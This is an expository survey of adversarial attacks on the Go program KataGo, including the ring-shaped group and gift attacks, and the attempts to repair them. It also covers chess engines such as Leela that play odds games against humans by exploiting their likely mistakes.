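The first attacker trained against KataGo won by getting it to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while the attacker's stray stones still kept it from scoring territory it seemed to own. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. A human referee might have awarded those games to KataGo, but KataGo lost under the scoring rules it was trained and configured to use.

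Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves to make. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a second attacker against it. This one found a more serious weakness, which also worked against KataGo without the restriction:

| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
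| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 visits. Its network had about 1 million parameters, compared with KataGo's 47 million. Wang and colleagues estimated that its training compute was 14% of KataGo's; a later estimate was 10%.

### The error with ring-shaped groups

The second attacker wins by capturing a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. It first places a few stones that look certain to be captured, and KataGo surrounds them. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, but it does not detect the threat. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

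David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the same liberties more than once. To evaluate a large group, the network has to pass information from one part of the group to the next. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round to where it started, and the network may not detect this. The network would then count far more liberties than the ring has.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring shape itself matters. In several positions, they changed one or two stones to break the ring while keeping the best move and the safety of every group the same, and KataGo's evaluation changed greatly.

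More search makes the error less common but doesn't eliminate it. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using 1 million visits, each from the last point where it could still have won. Even with 1 billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five. The attacker had also learned to set traps that were harder to foresee. In games it won against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 moves in games where KataGo searched less.

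### A winner that loses to beginners

The attacker is a poor Go player. Wang and colleagues let the public play against it on an online server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat it. The attacker beats KataGo but loses to these amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

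Elo ratings can't describe such a cycle, because they give each player a single number. Under the Elo formula, a 97.3% win rate implies that the attacker is about 620 points stronger than KataGo. Later estimates, extrapolated from games between programs, put KataGo at 4,096 visits about 1,250 points above the highest rating any human has reached. By the same formula, a player that far behind should win about one game in 1,300.

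The attacker's results also give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If players alternate colours and only winning counts, the value of the game is a 50% win rate. KataGo won 2.7% of its games at 4,096 visits, so it is exploitable for at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. Professionals and enthusiasts had practised against KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. As with the poker programs in the annual competition, good results against the usual opponents were a poor guide to worst-case performance.

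A stronger program can be easier to exploit. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tracked two new Go networks during self-play training and found that both became more vulnerable to the ring attack as they improved. An early version of KataGo also resisted one of the attacker's intermediate strategies better than later versions did. Wang and colleagues suggest that this version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the group under attack.

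### Why self-play did not provide a guarantee

Go has no hidden information, so a perfect player could play the same way against everyone, without randomising, and never do worse than the value of the game. KataGo also ignores who its opponent is, but it doesn't play perfectly.

Idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, but a program trained by self-play in practice may not be close to one, because self-play corrects an error only if the opponent exploits it. KataGo trained against a copy of itself with the same weakness, and ring-shaped groups are rare in normal play, so training did little to teach either side how to attack or defend them.

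KataGo's losses to weaker players weaken the case for ignoring an opponent's habits. Brown and Sandholm argued, in defense of Libratus's approach, that a player who exploits an opponent gives up protection against being exploited. A program that has only learned to beat itself may not have that protection. Cepheus had a measured exploitability close to zero, whereas KataGo had only a record of wins. KataGo's strategy was still excellent against people who did not know about its weakness, but that did not guarantee it would hold up against every opponent.

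Departing from such a strategy to exploit an opponent could add new weaknesses to the existing ones, but staying with it might not be safe either.

### Whether the attacker had an unfair advantage

The attacker queried KataGo's network about any position it wanted and played a million games against a copy that never changed, although it couldn't see the network's weights. An ordinary opponent can't query the network or play that many games against a fixed copy, so one could object that the experiment shows little about real matches.

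Wang and colleagues reply that anyone can get this access to a program they can run themselves, such as an open-source program like KataGo or a commercial one. They also tested the attack without this access, against two other superhuman programs. The attacker used KataGo's network to predict their moves, and won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs.

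Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, did much better after studying the attacker's games and using the same idea without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the online server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Pelrine went on to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and other people have since used ring attacks against several more programs.

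The access was probably essential for finding the weakness, since years of human play had not exposed it, but it wasn't needed to exploit the weakness afterwards. The objection is therefore stronger for a private program with an unusual design than for one trained the same way as a public program.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* wrote that KataGo might have one or two faults that extra training could remove, or that new attackers might always find another. Several attempted repairs have since tested this.

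The first defense was to train KataGo on positions from games it had lost to the attacker. From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from such positions, which Wu had selected. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions of KataGo, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000.

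Tseng and colleagues then tested KataGo's December 2023 network and found another ring attack and a different kind of trick, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently to recapture one. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group that the attacker had seemingly lost survives.

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then developed an attack with a larger ring, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. They started from an earlier attacker, so the additional training used less than 1% as much compute as KataGo's training.

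They also tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, a method similar to AlphaStar's league but simpler. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo usually beat all the attackers it had trained against, but its ordinary strength fell by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits. It still lost most of its games to a new attacker at that level of search.

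The third repair changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might explain its trouble with large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. The program reached about the level of a top human at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

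The new program made the same kind of mistake. In a position on an 11-by-11 board where Black was winning, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. After the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White 1.7%. The mistake rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely remaining explanation, but they did not test a strong program trained another way.

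The table shows how attackers trained specifically against each repaired program performed. The training compute for each attacker includes that of any earlier attackers it was built from.

| Repaired program | Attack | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Attacker's training cost (share of the program's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | – | 47% | – | 13% |
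| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a small group | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with many stones left open to capture | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

(The last cost is high because the vision transformer had only brief training. The extra training against it cost 73% as much as the program itself.)

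The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched a lot. The original attacker had won 72% of games even at 10 million visits, while none of the new attacks on KataGo won more than 56% at 65,536 visits. But each repair worked much better against known attacks than against new ones. The various ring attacks are nearly the same to a human, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all, but KataGo seems to have learned each variation separately.

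Pelrine could still beat the repaired programs by hand. He needed more than 20 attempts to make one attack work against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but the attack with the larger ring worked on the third attempt at 4,096 visits.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. This design reduced the original attack's average success rate from 70% to 24%. The researchers left other attacks to future work. Training on the attacker's positions had also stopped the original attack, so this result doesn't show that the hybrid would withstand a new one.

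The evidence so far favours the commenter's second possibility, though it doesn't rule out that enough training would remove the weakness. The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing a larger, stronger network that month, and the experiments don't show whether it or its successors have the same weakness.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing ways to generate varied attacks with less computing power, or replacing ordinary self-play with pool-based methods such as PSRO. They also propose updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. KataGo would then keep changing as the attacker trained, and its defence would depend on detecting what its opponents were doing.

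## Chess engines that play for an opponent's mistakes

Chess engines have been too strong for humans in ordinary games for about 20 years, so their developers offer odds games, in which the engine starts with a handicap such as a missing rook. The engine loses such a game if both sides play well, so it depends on its opponent's mistakes. The attacker that beat KataGo also depended on its opponent's mistakes, but it could practise against an exact copy of that opponent, while a chess engine can predict human errors only roughly.

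### Why perfect replies can be the wrong assumption

Chess engines have traditionally used minimax search, which assumes that each side always plays its best move. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, every move in a lost position is worth −1, so minimax doesn't favor moves that are harder for the opponent to answer. In a drawn position, it rates a move that leaves the opponent one safe reply the same as a move that leaves thirty.

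An engine that can't search to the end of the game chooses moves by comparing estimates, which can make it lose sooner. *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992) describes programs that gave up material to avoid a checkmate their opponents could never have found. The sacrifice made sense against a perfect player, but it made the game easier for the opponents these programs actually faced.

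Suppose instead that an engine can play a move that loses to the right reply and wins against any other. If the opponent goes wrong with probability q, the move is worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

A sure draw is worth 0, so the risky move is better only if the opponent errs more than half the time. At an error rate of 40%, its average result is -0.2. If the engine is otherwise certain to lose, any chance of an error makes the move worth playing. The same is true in a drawn position when the engine needs a win, because a draw is then as bad as a loss.

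### When a deliberate mistake pays

In *Non-Minimax Search Strategies for Use Against Fallible Opponents*, Reibman and Ballard found that designing a search for a fallible opponent helped, in some situations, at least as much as looking one move further ahead. Jansen later worked out when a program should make a deliberate mistake.

In Jansen's simplified game, each player always has one correct move and one mistake. The program knows which is which. The opponent errs with probability p, and the program's predictions of whether the opponent will err are wrong with probability e. The program considers a deliberate mistake only when it expects the opponent to answer the mistake wrongly and the correct move correctly. The mistake then pays if

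cost of opponent's mistake / cost of program's mistake > a(1 − a) / [(1 − 2e) × p(1 − p)]

where a = p + e − 2ep is how often the program predicts an error. The table gives this minimum ratio for several opponents:

| How often the opponent errs | 10% of predictions wrong | 25% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 | 8.4 | 25.5 |
| 33% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

A deliberate mistake never helps against an opponent who makes no errors. But an engine can choose between equally good moves without weakening its position, so even a weak model of the opponent is useful for that choice if it predicts better than chance.

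Jansen tested the idea in the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can usually win, and a database gives the number of moves it needs from every position. In 24 games by masters, the player with the queen made a mistake about one move in three, and each mistake delayed the win by an average of 2.24 moves. If a quarter of a program's predictions are wrong, it must gain at least 2.2 times as many moves from an opponent's mistake as it loses by its own. The average gain of 2.24 moves is therefore just enough to justify a mistake that loses one move.

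Jansen's programs played the side with the rook. Two reference programs always delayed the loss for as long as possible. The others could risk a faster loss if they predicted that the opponent would make a mistake. The predictions were based on the assumption that people like to give check and make short-term threats, and tend to miss quiet moves that leave the defender with no good move.

The first of these programs could give up as many as four moves at a time. Its opponents lost an average of 1.36 moves per turn, compared with 0.99 against a reference program, but subtracting the program's own mistakes reduces the 1.36 to 0.94. A version limited to three moves raised the average from 0.95 to 1.28, or 0.99 after the same subtraction. Both programs increased their opponents' errors by over a third, but the first program's own mistakes outweighed this gain and the second's cancelled most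 of it. Jansen also tested a limit of one move, which the theory favours, but in too few games to be conclusive.

One position shows how the method can work. The program's king had two reasonable moves. The better one left the opponent needing 19 moves to win, with five replies tied for best. The other left the opponent needing 18, with a single best reply that neither gave check nor made a threat. The program played the second move, and its opponent, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), chose a reply that lengthened the win by four moves.

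*Reference Fallible Endgame Play* proves that a defender should rule out such gambles once the attacker is competent enough.

### Opponent-model search

In 1993, Carmel and Markovitch in Israel and Iida and colleagues in the Netherlands independently developed opponent-model search. Unlike minimax, the method assumes that the program has an accurate model of how the opponent evaluates positions (Donkers, 2003, *Nosce Hostem*). At the opponent's turns, the search follows the move the model predicts, even if that move is bad, and the program then picks its own best reply.

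Donkers gives an example with five matches on a table. Two players take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player should take one, leaving four. Every reply then loses against correct play, so all three have the same minimax value. But if the second player knows that the first never takes three, the second can win by taking one match, leaving three. Whatever the first player does next, the second can take the rest. The other two replies still lose.

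If the model is wrong in this example, the second player is no worse off, because the game was already lost. In a drawn chess position, the same kind of error could lead to a loss, which is a risk of any best response to a wrong model.

Assuming less about the opponent can reduce this risk. *Strategies Anticipating a Difference in Search Depth using Opponent-Model Search* (2001) describes a version of opponent-model search that assumes only that the opponent looks fewer moves ahead, and reports successful tests in Othello. Donkers developed another version that treats the opponent as a mixture of several known types. Even so, Donkers concluded that opponent-model search was less widely applicable than researchers had expected, and by 2003 nobody had used it in a tournament program.

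### Contempt

Engine developers have more often used a simpler adjustment called contempt, which makes an engine play as if its opponent were weaker. The basic form scores a draw as slightly worse than an even position, so the engine avoids repeating moves and plays on. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, had a contempt setting until its developers removed it in 2021. Like the tilted payoffs in Polaris, contempt changes the value of a result without modelling the opponent's moves.

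Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned through self-play, has a more detailed version. Its neural network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes how the engine adjusts these estimates for the strength of both players and the difference between them. Sadler's *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* gives the example of using Leela to find openings against someone rated 400 points lower.

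The developers suggested settings for knight odds that describe a player rated 2700 facing one rated 2450. For a game that White must win, they suggested counting a draw as a loss. They also warned that play gradually becomes too aggressive as contempt increases. Contempt does not change the network's initial move suggestions, so they recommended searching at least 10,000 positions for it to take full effect.

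### A network for odds games

The first odds-playing versions of Leela used ordinary networks with contempt. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), these versions played much worse as the handicap grew. They did especially badly without a bishop, because the network often evaluated positions as if the bishop were still there.

The developers then trained a network specifically for odds games. According to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), they started from an existing Leela network and trained it further on knight-odds games between the original version with contempt and an engine that imitated strong humans. The new network could therefore learn which positions such an opponent finds difficult, and it no longer needed contempt to account for them.

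### Limiting the opponent's search

More search sometimes made Leela's odds versions play worse. As Leela looked further ahead, it found the opponent's best replies and began to play as it would against a strong engine. The developers therefore limited the search to about 800 positions per move at queen odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) presents a way to search deeper without assuming a stronger opponent. Leela's search visits promising moves more often than others. In Joshi's method, Leela searches the opponent's replies as usual for a set number of visits, then keeps each reply's share of the visits fixed. It continues to search its own moves normally.

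Suppose that after ten visits, eight have gone to a natural reply that loses and two to the reply that refutes Leela's move. If the search freezes there, Leela's move gets a value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An ordinary search would continue, give nearly all its later visits to the refutation and lower the value towards −1.

Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search: win rate | Search-contempt: win rate |
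|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

This is the clearest evidence that assuming imperfect replies helps, because the handicap and opponent stayed the same. Joshi also reports that the change improved the odds versions' results against people online by about 150 rating points.

### Results against people

The results below come mainly from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Marcogio9 reported the Lenderman games. The Benjamin practice games come from Larry Kaufman's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2024), and the Nakamura matches from his *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the odds versions on home computers. A win scores one point and a draw half a point.

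| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Opponent's time, plus extra per move | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 3 of 10 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024, unofficial | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 15 of 18 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 of 14 |
| Joel Benjamin, practice games to January 2025 | Knight | 10 min + 3 s | 69 of 77 |
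| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz (a few minutes each) | 14 of 16 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 of 14 |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 44.5 of 59 |
| Players rated 1900 to 2463, November 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22 of 31 |
| Jeffery Xiong, early 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14 of 34 |
| Felix Xie, early 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 32 of 57 |

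Navara played the version of Leela with contempt, and Liang, who had almost the same rating, played the one with the new network. Leela scored 30% against Navara and 68% against Liang, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. The new network probably helped, but two short matches against different people can't show how much.

Time pressure on its human opponents also accounts for much of Leela's success. Kaufman estimates that Leela, when giving rook odds, performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 when its opponents had 90 minutes. Leela played at blitz speed in both cases. Kaufman suggests that an even contest at the longer time limit would need an opponent rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

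In the November 2025 event, Leela kept positions complicated until its human opponents overlooked something. They rarely lost through one obvious blunder. Nobody won with a Stockfish accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

In the 2026 challenge, Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela often played for blocked positions, where its opponents couldn't easily use their extra material. Several grandmasters failed before Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize. Xiong's 20–14 total is about one standard error above an even score, so it is weak evidence that Xiong is the stronger player at these odds.

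### Human error in general and one person's errors

Leela's odds versions are designed for opponents who make mistakes, but they don't model the individual opponent. Contempt represents an opponent by a rating. The odds network learned from games against an imitation of strong humans in general. Search-contempt models the opponent with a shallow version of Leela's own search, which might miss different things than a person would.

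Kaufman regularly updates Leela's prepared list of openings by removing those that have gone badly. Like Libratus's overnight repairs, these changes are based on games against people, but the new version is then used against every opponent.

A general assumption about opponents' strength can suit some opponents better than others. In the November 2025 event, Leela played as if its opponents were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. When the opening went badly, it often allowed a draw by repetition. Weaker players accepted these draws, although Leela would probably have beaten many of them if the game had continued. Leela might have won more points with a model of each opponent's strength.

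Researchers at the University of Toronto, Cornell University and Microsoft released the chess engine Maia in 2020 to predict human moves rather than find the best ones. They trained separate versions on games by people at different rating levels, from 1100 to 1900. These versions choose moves without looking ahead and correctly predict about half of people's moves. Diplodocus, a program that plays Diplomacy, combined a similar imitation of human play with a search for high-scoring moves.

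An engine could use Maia's probabilities to decide whether to set a trap that wins if the opponent errs and loses otherwise. Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If Maia gives the losing replies a combined probability of 60%, the trap has an expected value of 0.2, which is better than a sure draw. If the true probability is 45%, the expected value is −0.1, and the draw is better. Maia's rating levels are also well below those of the grandmasters who play Leela, so the engine would need a model of stronger players to use this method against them.

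The researchers later trained versions of Maia on the games of individual players. These versions predicted their player's moves several percentage points more accurately than the general versions, but each needed thousands of that player's games. Xiong's 34 games against Leela would be far too few. Against a new opponent, an engine has to rely mainly on errors that many people make.

### What the engine risks

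In a lost position, the value of the game is −1, the lowest possible result, so every strategy is safe. An engine that starts without a queen can therefore try any trap. A perfect opponent might win sooner as a result, but the speed of a loss doesn't affect the score.

This changes when the opponent makes a serious mistake. If the position is now a draw, another losing gamble could forfeit the half point the engine has gained. The engine would still do no worse than it could have guaranteed from the start, much as a program that risks only what its opponent's mistakes have given it stays above the value of the game. Leela's developers now have it search more positions once the game is no longer lost.

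An ordinary game starts even, so an engine that plays for mistakes risks a worse result from the first move. Joshi gives an example from games in which Leela played itself, using search-contempt with a limit of five visits. In an even position, it chose a pawn move that looked roughly equal after a shallow search but was worth −0.82 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), which is nearly a loss against a perfect opponent.

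About half of these games ended in a win for one side, compared with about 5% when Leela used ordinary search and always played its preferred move. Joshi suggests training Leela on such games because they include positions that it evaluates incorrectly and would otherwise rarely reach. This training might make Leela less vulnerable to attacks like the one on KataGo, but Joshi did not test that.
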